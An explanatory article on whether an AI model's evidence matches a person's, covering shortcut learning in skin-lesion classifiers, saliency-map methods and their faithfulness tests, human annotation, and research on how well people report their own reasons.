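# Human-AI alignment in explanation: when a model's reasons match a person's, and what that means for deployment

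## What it means for a model and a person to have the same reasons

Human-AI alignment in explanation is the degree to which an AI system's output depends on the same grounds that a person would give for the same judgement. Elsewhere in the field, "alignment" most often means the fit between a system's behaviour and human values. A system and a doctor may both classify a skin lesion as malignant, but on different grounds. Researchers care about this mainly because a system that gives the right answer on bad grounds can give a wrong one when circumstances change. In this section, *model evidence* means the parts of an input, or the concepts, that a model's output depended on, and *human evidence* means those that a person gives or marks as grounds for the same judgement.

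### A right answer from a mark on the photograph

A *classifier* is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a classifier might take a photograph of a skin lesion and return "malignant" or "benign". Engineers collect *training data*, in this case photographs that already have a diagnosis, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those diagnoses as closely as possible, so nobody writes the rule by hand. A *feature* is any property of the photograph that can affect the output, such as the colour of a pixel, the raggedness of a border, or a smear of ink on the skin nearby.

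This procedure does not favour medical features over other features. MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?* opens with a model that correctly predicts cancer from an unrelated blip on a clinical photo. The blip could realistically be surgical ink. Surgeons outline lesions they intend to cut out, so ink and malignancy may well occur together in a hospital's archive.

Engineers normally check a classifier by holding back a random share of the photographs as a test set and counting how many it gets right. This check cannot reveal that the classifier relies on ink, because the test photographs come from the same archive and carry ink in about the same proportions. Suppose half of the archive's lesions are malignant, and ink appears beside 90 per cent of the malignant ones and 10 per cent of the benign ones. The rule "ink means malignant" is then right on 90 per cent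 of the training photographs and about 90 per cent of the test photographs. In a clinic that photographs lesions before anyone marks them, a classifier using this rule would label every lesion benign and miss every melanoma.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this kind of failure its usual name. A *shortcut* is a feature, or a decision rule relying on that feature, that predicts the answer in the available data but fails when conditions change. The paper gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned location. At least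 three rules fit the original images equally well: shape, location and a count of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars). Telling them apart requires a test on systematically different images, since all three rules also fit new images from the same source.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical example, a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. Its output depended on signs of which hospital had made the scan, such as a metal token in the picture, combined with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined how gentian violet ink markings relate to the performance of a melanoma network already approved as a medical device in the European market. A later study, *Discrimination Between Invasive and In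 Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, reports that markings beside benign moles led one model to put several of them in a more serious category, significantly lowering its specificity (the share of benign lesions correctly called benign). The study still included marked photographs in its own data. Ink was probably less of a problem there because all the lesions needed excision and none was benign, but the paper notes a theoretical risk that the more suspicious-looking melanomas were the ones with outlines.

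### Five ways to agree

Angie Boggust, who led the research that MIT News covered, said that at one end of her scale "your model made the decision for the exact same reason a human did", a phrase that could mean at least five things.

The weakest form of agreement is the **same answer**. The ink classifier and the dermatologist agree only that the lesion is malignant. Earlier language models provide some evidence that answers and grounds vary separately. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, took eight models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They correlated the words that each output was sensitive to with the words that people used to explain the example. BERT-base, right 48 per cent of the time, had the highest agreement with people, at 0.21 above a random baseline. ELECTRA-large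 was the most accurate model, at 58 per cent, but its agreement was 0.07. These results suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to agreement on evidence. They do not measure how often right answers rest on odd grounds, because the agreement scores come from examples that the models got wrong, and people were partly explaining what had misled the model.

A stronger sense is that the model and the person rely on the **same parts of the input**. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) treats the model evidence and the human evidence as two sets of pixels or words and measures how much they overlap. A dermatologist tried the method on a melanoma classifier. In another example, a model correctly labelled a photograph of an electric locomotive, but the important pixels were on the surrounding train tracks and none were inside the box that people had drawn around the engine. The tracks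 play the same role in this example as the ink does in the medical one.

Even when the important pixels all lie inside the lesion, the model and the dermatologist may not share the **same concepts**. She might judge the lesion by its irregular border, while the classifier's output depends on the number of dark pixels. An outline of the area that mattered would be identical for both. In the stars and moons example, a rule about shape and a rule that counts white pixels also draw on exactly the same pixels. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which standard image networks label an elephant. The networks rely on texture that is on the cat, where a person would also look, but a person goes by the shape.

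A model and a person who share the same concepts can still differ in how they **weigh considerations**. Let *b* be the irregularity of a lesion's border and *s* its size, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the dermatologist's judgement behaves like 0.8*b* + 0.2*s*, the classifier's like 0.2*b* + 0.8*s*, and each calls a lesion malignant above 0.5. On a large ragged lesion (*b* = 0.9, *s* = 0.9), both arrive at 0.9. On a small ragged lesion that is an early melanoma (*b* = 0.9, *s* = 0.2), she arrives at 0.76 and the classifier at 0.34, so the classifier misses it. The weights are invented, and people may not weigh things by adding them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) notes that some philosophers deny that reasons combine by simple addition and hold that their force changes with context. The example still shows that two judges can use the same criteria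 and agree on typical cases, yet disagree on a case where a mistake is serious.

Finally, a model and a person can have the **same stated reasons**, but this doesn't guarantee any of the other kinds of agreement. A program attached to the classifier could write a sentence explaining each output. The classifier could weigh border and size exactly as the dermatologist does while the sentence mentions only colour. More worryingly, the sentence could cite an irregular border, in the phrasing of a dermatology textbook, when the output depended on ink.

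A model and a person can also agree on the evidence and reach different answers. Boggust and colleagues found a picture of a snowploughing truck where the pixels the model relied on closely matched the box a person had drawn, but the model labelled it "pickup". Two dermatologists could weigh every criterion alike and still differ because one sets a lower threshold for "malignant".

### The reason behind a verdict and the reason for it

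So far "reason" has meant two different things. Philosophers of action distinguish a *normative reason*, which in T. M. Scanlon's phrase is "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way, from a *motivating reason*, the consideration someone actually acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. If she introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that benefit is her motivating reason but gives her, as minister, no normative reason, even though the tax may still be a good one.

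The distinction applies to judgements, such as a diagnosis, as well as to actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* separates the reasons for which someone holds a belief from good reasons that the person has but does not base the belief on. Bondy and Carter observe in *Well-Founded Belief* that people often have good reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones, which does not make the belief false. Similarly, the lesion classifier's photograph contains both the ragged border, which would justify the verdict, and the ink, which produced it. The fault is hard to see because a dermatologist who inspects the photograph finds a good reason for "malignant" and may naturally assume that the output was based on it.

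Writers on AI often draw the same distinction with the words *explanation* and *justification*. In its discussion of law, *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) says that an explanation identifies the main factors that led to a decision, while a justification sets out why the decision is right and just. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), however, AI research has still not converged on a definition of either term. People affected by a decision may well want both. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system gave her a low credit score. They argue that she is entitled to a reason that would justify the refusal, and that it is not enough to tell her that a reliable but incomprehensible algorithm produced the score.

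### What "the model's reason" can mean

Most accounts of acting for a reason require a belief. A minister who supports a tax because it will help her husband's company, for example, must believe that it will help. It is doubtful whether an image classifier believes anything. Cappelen and Dever presume that AI systems lack mental states, and they leave open which kind of human reason an account of AI explanation should copy.

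One way to avoid the problem is to appeal to *explanatory reasons*, which many philosophers recognise besides normative and motivating reasons. An explanatory reason accounts for what someone did without necessarily favouring it or motivating it. Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened. The alleged infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Explanatory reasons don't have to be facts about beliefs, so "the ink was the model's reason" can mean just that the output depended on the ink.

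We can test for dependence. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's score for a photograph *x*, and let *x*′ be the same photograph with only the ink removed. The more *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*′) differ, the more the score depended on the ink. If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.20, the ink was responsible for the verdict, whatever else the photograph contained. Animal psychologists use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, although rats have crude colour vision at best. When the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint, the rats could no longer do it.

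This reading has a counterpart in the theory of belief. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists several accounts of what it is to hold a belief for a reason. On a causal account, the reason causes the belief. On a doxastic account, the reason has to seem to the believer to be a good one. On a dispositional account, the believer would revise or give up the belief if they lost the reason. Another kind of account is based on what the believer would say to defend the belief. The dispositional account fits a classifier almost unchanged, with "output" in place of "belief", but the doxastic account does not fit because it requires someone to whom a reason can seem good.

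The test can miss features that the model relies on. Suppose the ink alone, or the ragged border alone, is enough to push the score over the threshold. Erasing only the ink or smoothing only the border then leaves the verdict unchanged, so a tester who changes one feature at a time may conclude that the verdict depended on neither. The tester has to change both together to see that it depended on them.

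A deeper difficulty is knowing what to call the feature. Cappelen and Dever discuss a network that detects stop signs. They argue that its training establishes only that it responds to some structural property that most of the positive training pictures have and most of the negative ones lack, possibly one that no human language can express. A few strips of coloured tape can remove that property from a stop sign that a human driver would still recognise. Two networks with the same training data can respond to different properties and disagree only on the occasional new picture. Similarly, a tester who smooths a lesion's border and sees the score fall has shown only that the output depends on something the smoothing altered. It takes more tests, on many lesions and with other alterations, to establish whether this is what a dermatologist means by an irregular border. Cappelen and Dever conclude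 that explainable AI needs a theory of what a system's states mean, and that looking inside the network will not supply one. The dependence reading requires much less than such a theory, but it is enough to identify a model's reliance on the ink.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and expert alignment

Users rarely run such tests. They receive an explanation, such as a highlighted photograph or a sentence, and have to judge its value. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for explanations that language models write, distinguishes three qualities that are easy to confuse. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reports what the model's output depended on. *Plausibility* is how reasonable the explanation seems to its reader. *Expert alignment* is how much it relies on the criteria that specialists in the field use.

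Take the classifier whose output depends on ink alone, and imagine that a patient reads one of the following explanations for the verdict "malignant".

| Explanation | Faithful | Plausible to the patient | Expert-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is purple ink beside the lesion." | yes | no | no |
| "Hairs are growing out of the lesion." | no | yes | no |
| "Part of the lesion has faded to a scar-like white." | no | no | yes |

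Suppose a model classifies a mole as melanoma because of ink in the photograph, and three explanations are offered: the mole has hairs, part of it has faded, and there is ink in the photograph. Hairs on a mole can look alarming, but dermatologists do not treat them as a sign of melanoma. Fading looks to most people like healing, but dermatologists call it regression and count it as a warning sign. All three explanations may describe the photograph accurately, but only the one about ink is faithful, because it describes what the model used.

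Havaldar and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with an explanation that is plausible and faithful but relies on features clinicians seldom use. An experienced clinician would give much more weight to advanced age and a raised temperature than to the patient's demeanour, so a model that predicted sepsis correctly from demeanour alone would have low expert alignment even if its explanation were faithful.

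Havaldar and colleagues define expert alignment as whether the model reasons as an expert would. However, they score the text of the explanation, which shows how the model reached its output only if the explanation is faithful. The sentence about fading would score well on expert alignment even if the classifier were responding to ink. Plausibility also depends on the reader. The same sentence is plausible to a dermatologist but not to a patient, so the unfaithful explanation may most easily convince the reader best qualified to judge the lesion.

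## Recording the evidence each side used

To compare a classifier's evidence with a dermatologist's, researchers need both in the same form, such as two sets of pixels on one photograph. Neither record exists beforehand. The classifier returns only a score, so engineers must estimate what the score depended on. The dermatologist can mark the areas she relied on, but her marks depend on the question she is asked, and she may not know exactly what influenced her.

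### Scoring the parts of the input

Researchers usually estimate what evidence a model used with a *saliency map*, which scores each input feature by its importance to the model's output. When the input is a photograph, analysts tend to view the scores as a heat map laid over the image. The quantity computed as importance differs considerably between methods.

*Plain gradients* measure sensitivity. Let *F*(*x*) be the classifier's score for "malignant" on a photograph *x* with pixel values *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. The importance of pixel *i* is the derivative ∂*F*/∂*xᵢ*, the rate at which *F* changes when that pixel changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradients can miss an important feature. Suppose *F* rises from 0 to 1 with the first unit of ink and then stays at 1, and the photograph contains two units. Slightly more or less ink doesn't change the score, so the gradient for ink is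 zero, even though removing all the ink would lower the score from 1 to 0.

*Integrated Gradients* deals with this by collecting gradients along a path. The analyst picks a baseline input *b* that represents the absence of the features, often an all-black image, and moves in a straight line from *b* to *x*. The score for feature *i* is

IG*ᵢ*(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*/∂*xᵢ* at the point *b* + *α*(*x* − *b*)] d*α*

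where *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In words, this is the average gradient along the path multiplied by the distance the feature travelled. In the ink example the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplied by two units of ink, that gives 1, which is the whole score.

For example, the method can divide the credit for *F* = *x*₁·*x*₂ between its two features at the point (2, 3). With a baseline of (0, 0), the path runs through the points (2*α*, 3*α*).

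- The derivative with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂, which is 3*α* on the path and averages 1.5. Multiplied by 2, this gives *x*₁ a score of 3.
- The derivative with respect to *x*₂ is *x*₁, which is 2*α* on the path and averages 1. Multiplied by 3, this gives *x*₂ a score of 3.

The scores sum to 6, the output at (2, 3). In general they sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*b*). Plain gradients at the same point are 3 for *x*₁ and 2 for *x*₂, which would rank *x*₁ higher.

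The scores depend on the baseline. Using (1, 1) instead of (0, 0) changes them to 2 and 3. This is a practical problem for skin lesions because the factor (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) is zero for any pixel that equals the baseline. With a black baseline, the blackest parts of a mole score close to zero even if the classifier relies on them heavily.

*Grad-CAM* works on larger units than pixels. It was designed for convolutional networks, image classifiers that pass a photograph through successive layers of filters. The last of these layers holds a stack of small grids, each recording where in the picture one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each cell in a grid and averages these gradients to get the grid's weight. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to cover the photograph.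 For example, if two grids have weights 2 and −1, a cell with values 3 and 1 scores 5, while a cell with values 0 and 4 totals −4 and is set to 0. A common size is a 7-by-7 grid for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and ink right beside a lesion can fall in the same cell as the lesion's border.

Gradients require access to the network's internals, whereas *LIME* requires only the ability to run it. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, hides random combinations of patches and records the classifier's score for each altered version. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches are visible, counting versions close to the original more heavily, and uses each patch's weight as its measure of importance. Because the weights describe the sum and not the classifier itself, they are only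 as accurate as the sum's fit to the classifier around that one photograph. Boggust and colleagues used 1,000 altered versions of each image for their melanoma and object classifiers.

*Sufficient Input Subsets* (SIS) returns a set of features that is enough for the decision without the rest. Starting from the whole input, the procedure masks one feature at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the score least. It then restores features to the fully masked input, beginning with the last one it removed, until the score passes a chosen threshold. Running the procedure again on the remaining features can produce a second sufficient set, so SIS can find both the ink and the ragged border when either would be enough for the verdict.

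### From scores to a set

All of these methods except SIS give every feature a score, while an outline drawn by a person contains only some of the pixels. To compare the two, analysts usually choose a threshold to convert the scores into a set of features.

Researchers use several rules to decide which pixels or words count as the model's evidence. For plain gradients, Boggust and colleagues kept the pixels that scored more than one standard deviation above the image's mean. For LIME, they kept the five patches that contributed most to the prediction. For Integrated Gradients on text, they added words in descending order of score until the model reached its original prediction with 85 per cent confidence. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) matched the size of the model's set to the share of words that people highlighted. Annotators highlighted about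 30 per cent of the words in a film-review sentence, so the model's set for a 20-word sentence would contain about six words.

The rule for selecting patches can decide whether the model's evidence matches the dermatologist's. Suppose a lesion photograph is cut into eight patches, where the ink scores 10, two patches of the lesion's border score 5 each, four patches of skin score 1 each and the last patch scores 0. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 3.2, so only the ink scores more than one standard deviation above the mean. A top-three rule keeps the ink and both border patches. The same scores yield a set entirely outside the dermatologist's outline under the first rule and a set mostly inside it under the second. Boggust and colleagues describe their approach as robust to the choice of threshold, and it may well be for the patterns they looked for, but the result for a single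 photograph can depend on that choice.

Analysts must also decide how to handle negative scores, which mark features that pushed the output away from the class in question. Prasad and colleagues took absolute values because the human explanations they used mixed reasons for the right answer with guesses about what had misled the model. With absolute values, a patch of healthy skin that lowered the melanoma score can enter the set alongside the border that raised it.

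### Whether the maps are faithful

A heat map centred on the lesion looks convincing whether or not the classifier used the lesion. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether a map depends on the model at all. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. This erases what the network had learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it got more than 95 per cent of its training examples right, which it could do only by memorising them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

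Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map however much of the network was random. For Integrated Gradients, the signed scores lost nearly all correlation with the originals once the top layers were random, but the absolute values still traced the shape of the bird in the picture. Someone looking at the map could easily have taken it for a real explanation. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a classifier, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

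*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test on purpose-built pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed, so whether a method passes depends partly on the pictures used. A method that passes can still highlight the wrong pixels, because the test only checks whether the map changes when the network does.

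The harder test is whether a map helps someone find a shortcut they don't already suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, each tied to one class. To confirm that a model had learned a shortcut, they added it to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the tied class. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85 per cent of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every shortcut.

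They then made three comparisons:

- On images with the shortcut, did the explanation of the faulty model point to it?
- On images without it, did the faulty model's explanations differ from a normal model's?
- On images with the shortcut, did a normal model's explanation point to it anyway?

The tested saliency methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, could pick out a visible tag or stripe when the analyst knew what to look for. They did worse on the blur. On images without the shortcut, none of the methods reliably distinguished a faulty model from a normal one, and the saliency methods also raised false alarms about normal models.

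In the same study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw explanations and others saw only predictions, and the experimenters warned a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, no type of explanation helped people detect the fault. With it, Adebayo and colleagues found evidence of a benefit from only one type, a method that tests a model's dependence on a concept the user names in advance, and only when the shortcut was visible. The participants were not specialists judging pictures from their own field. A dermatologist might do better with lesions, but she would still have to think of ink as a possible shortcut before she could use the method to test for it.

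*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers more hope that some explanation methods can detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a common scale for measuring how well different kinds of explanation do this. Such evaluations require models with known, planted faults and clean models for comparison, and a hospital with one classifier and one archive of photographs has no clean model.

The most direct recent evidence comes from Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each, under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information, and in the third there were no watermarks. The networks in the first condition learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance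 that a network scores a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on pictures with the same pattern of watermarks and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

The watermark stood out in the saliency maps for all the networks, although it should stand out mainly for those that learned to use it if the maps reveal what a network has learned. Across five methods, including Integrated Gradients, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how much importance the watermarked area received. Whether the watermark had been tied to a class in training explained at most 3 per cent. An edge detector again produced similar pictures. Clark and colleagues suggest re-examining earlier successes of saliency maps, such as the widely cited case in which one showed that a horse classifier relied on a photographer's watermark.

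Some of those highlights may have correctly shown that the watermark affected the output. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.85 on the test set where watermarks appeared mostly with dogs, so the watermark probably did affect some of their outputs. But a map could correctly show that the watermark mattered on a given picture without showing whether the network had learned a shortcut or was disturbed by something unfamiliar. An engineer needs to know which, because only a learned shortcut inflates the accuracy on the hospital's own test set. Clark and colleagues didn't test plain gradients, Grad-CAM or LIME, so the result may not extend to them.

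A map also cannot highlight a feature that is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch and then often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause of one of these mistakes because the patch was absent, but tracing the prediction back to influential training images did. The ink classifier's worst error, in which it classifies a melanoma as benign because nobody has marked it, would be equally hard to explain from a map of that photograph.

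Newer methods look for patterns across a whole dataset, which guards against reading too much into one example. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and compares the rankings from different models using statistical tests. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps to show recurring locations. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) describe a film review in which the word "memorable" has an importance of 0.48. This might suggest that more strongly positive words would score at least as high, but only 3.1 per cent of such words did in their data. However, if a method highlights any sharp-edged object, averaging many of its maps will not correct the error.

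### Removing the feature

Deleting or replacing a feature is a stronger test because it measures the dependence directly. Zhou and colleagues describe a gradient as the output's sensitivity to infinitesimal changes, and an occlusion score as the change in the output after someone blanks the feature out. Both describe the model correctly, but an engineer who wants to know what the classifier would have output without the ink needs the occlusion score. The studies of saliency maps also rely on this kind of test. Adebayo and colleagues knew which of their models were faulty because they had inserted the tag and watched the predictions change.

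In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan give an example with handwritten digits. They put a small coloured square in the corner of each picture and trained one network on data where the colour matched the digit and another on data where the colours were random. On pictures with matching colours, the networks had similar accuracies of 99.6 and 98.1 per cent. When the researchers randomised the colours, the first network's accuracy fell to 46.1 per cent and the second's stayed at 98.1. The drop showed, without a heat map, that the first network relied on the square. In this simple case, plain gradients also pointed to the square.

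It is hard to choose what to put in the feature's place. A black rectangle over the ink creates a photograph unlike any in the training data, and the classifier might score the rectangle as a very dark lesion. Healthy skin copied from the same photograph is a better replacement, though a visible seam could add a new edge. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the choices that can affect such tests, including the size of the pieces removed, the replacement, and whether the tester tracks the score for the predicted class or the correct one. Fixed replacement values can distort the results, so some researchers use replacements that look more like real data.

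Another approach is to delete the pixels a map ranks as most important from the training images too, and train a new network on them, so that the deletions are familiar to it. If the map had found the important pixels, removing them should hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that Hooker and colleagues found several methods performed close to random on this test. But the retrained network is a different model and can use evidence the original ignored, so the test partly measures how much information remains in the images.

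A map and a deletion test can be used together. The map takes little effort to make and may suggest that ink is worth testing, and the deletion test shows whether that suggestion was right. If nothing in the map points to ink, the deletion test helps only if someone has another reason to test ink.

### Boxes, outlines and highlighted words

The human record is an *annotation*, a mark or statement of the evidence a person gives for a judgement. Each kind of annotation leaves out something different.

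| Kind of record | What the person does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | Draws a rectangle round an object | Which part of the object counted; the corners are background |
| Expert outline | Traces the edge of a lesion | Which property of the lesion counted, and anything beyond its edge |
| Highlighted words | Marks the words that support an answer | How the words combine |
| Written criteria | Names properties, such as an irregular border | Where in this picture the property appears |
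| Eye tracking | Looks at the picture while a device records her gaze | Whether what she looked at affected her judgement |

Boxes and outlines are the most convenient because many datasets already include them. But the people who drew them were usually marking where something was rather than what made them identify it. For the melanoma classifier, Boggust and colleagues used outlines from a public collection of lesion images. Such an outline would be the same for a melanoma and a harmless mole of the same shape, so it cannot show why one of them was called malignant. It can also exclude relevant evidence because, as the dermatologist in their study noted, cancerous cells can lie beyond the edge of the pigment.

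Researchers sometimes infer which evidence people use without asking them. For a network that decides whether a face is smiling, Bang and colleagues defined the human evidence as the region around the corners of the mouth, which had already been marked. This is reasonable for smiles, although people may also look at the eyes. The equivalent for skin lesions would be to assume that everything inside the outline counts equally, but dermatologists give some features more weight than others.

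Highlighted words come closer to a person's reasons, since annotators choose them to support an answer. Written criteria come closest for an expert, who can name a property that an outline can't show, such as uneven colour. Someone then has to decide whether a highlighted patch of pixels corresponds to that property. Eye tracking records where a person looks without asking what mattered to them. A dermatologist may look at a hair for two seconds and dismiss it, or notice a lesion's asymmetry without fixing on any one spot. Researchers can check how far what people look at matches what they later mark for some material, because the film reviews that Jakobsen and colleagues used come from a collection with eye-tracking recordings.

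Annotations can also be wrong, and comparing them with the model's evidence is one way to find the errors. Boggust and colleagues spent 45 minutes with one of the inventors of SIS, going back over beer reviews the researcher had used to develop the method. Each review came with scores for aspects of the beer, such as its appearance or taste, and with marks on the sentences about each aspect. The researcher had originally skimmed the reviews in a large unsorted file. This time the software grouped them by how the marked words related to the words the model relied on.

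One group contained reviews where the model predicted the appearance score correctly from words outside the marked sentences. In some of these reviews, the annotators had missed sentences about appearance or marked the wrong ones, a problem the researcher had never noticed before. Such a mismatch would normally suggest that the model had used a shortcut. The same session also revealed a real fault in the model, which sometimes predicted a good appearance score from the word "beautiful" alone, though that word could praise almost any aspect of a beer. Annotation errors and model faults can both produce a low agreement score, so someone has to read the examples before blaming the model.

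### When annotators disagree

Even careful annotators may mark different evidence for the same answer. Jakobsen and colleagues recruited 744 people in six groups, defined by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). Each person answered about ten questions and highlighted the words that supported each answer. Two of the three datasets asked whether a review was positive or negative, and the third asked common-sense questions. People often explain someone else's choice badly, so the researchers let them choose their own answer first, which most earlier collections had not done.

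To separate disagreement about evidence from disagreement about answers, the researchers compared highlights only where all six groups had given the same answer. Each dataset had between 152 and 209 such items. The groups still marked different words. On average, White annotators' highlights were the most similar to the other groups', and young Black annotators' were the least similar, especially for reviews. In one item, all six groups agreed that you would find people standing in a line outside at a bus depot. A person could reasonably reach that answer from "people standing", from "a line outside" or from the whole phrase.

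They also extracted important words from 16 language models of the time and compared these with each group's highlights. On reviews, the models' words generally matched the highlights of older annotators better than those of younger annotators of the same ethnicity, except among white annotators on film reviews. Averaged over the models, agreement was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054, which is modest but nearly a fifth of the average. Only one person from each group annotated each item, and each group had between 26 and 50 members per dataset, so the gap is not a precise estimate of how whole populations differ. The scores also depend on the threshold and the attribution method, and earlier work had found that the study's two methods often gave uncorrelated results.

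For a skin classifier, annotators might differ by training as well as background. Dermatologists from two hospitals could agree that a lesion is malignant but outline different parts of it. A single "human" mask would hide this difference, and a model could then score lower for matching an outline the mask left out.

How researchers convert human reasons into scores also matters. Prasad and colleagues took written explanations from people who had fooled a language model and turned them into importance scores for the words of the input in three ways. For the "hard" scores, they marked the words that also appeared in the explanation, except common words such as "the". For the "soft" scores, they gave a second model the explanation along with the original text and measured which words its output was sensitive to. For the "expert" scores, three of the researchers marked the words they thought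 the explainer had considered important, on a sample of 60 examples.

The hard, soft and expert scores were all meant to represent the same human judgement, but they barely agreed. The rank correlation was 0.24 between the hard and expert scores, 0.14 between the soft and expert scores, and 0.11 between the hard and soft scores. Agreement with a model's Integrated Gradients scores therefore depended on which human scores were used. For BERT-base, it was 0.21 above the random baseline with the hard scores, 0.14 with the soft and 0.39 with the expert. BERT-base still ranked first with all three, so the ranking of models was at least partly consistent. The absolute level of agreement means little unless the reader knows how the researchers obtained the human scores.

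### Whether people know their own reasons

All of these methods except eye tracking assume that people can report what they based their judgement on. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson challenged that assumption in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices, and that they explain them by giving whatever reason would normally be plausible.

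Critics accepted many of the examples but not the general conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that people probably can report their mental processes sometimes, and that the useful question is when. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the answer depends on what researchers ask and when they ask it. People who think aloud during a task can report what they are attending to, but people who are later asked "why" have to reconstruct their reasons, which makes the kind of error that Nisbett and Wilson found more likely. The stockings study also measured an influence across many shoppers, so it cannot show which individuals chose the right-hand pair because of its position and which would have picked it anyway.

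Most annotation resembles the later "why" question. A dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance and then trace its ragged border because the textbook lists it. Her outline would then record a normative reason for the diagnosis, but not necessarily her motivating one. The difference matters to a researcher asking whether a classifier and a dermatologist judge in the same way, but less to a hospital asking whether the classifier relies on medically sound evidence, because the ragged border is sound evidence whether or not she noticed it first.

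Researchers can test human evidence much as they test a model's, by removing the rest of the text. For *PALRACE* (2021), a reading-comprehension dataset, 179 students marked at most five words in a passage that were relevant to a question. At least a week later, participants had to answer from a version of the passage that showed only the marked words, with all other letters replaced by "z". This is close to the idea behind SIS because it tests whether the marked words are enough to answer the question, but it does not show that those words led the person who marked them to their answer. Participants also earned a bonus for correct answers in the second session, which encouraged them to mark words that would be useful later.

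### Models as stand-ins for human judges

Annotation and user studies are slow and expensive, which is a reason to consider using models in place of people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, as substitutes for the participants in five published studies of AI explanations. The original participants had used explanations to improve a classifier, learn about blood alcohol, decide when to rely on a prediction, respond to a loan rejection or choose a film. The paper adapted each task for the models and compared the resulting rankings, such as which type of explanation taught best, with those from the human studies.

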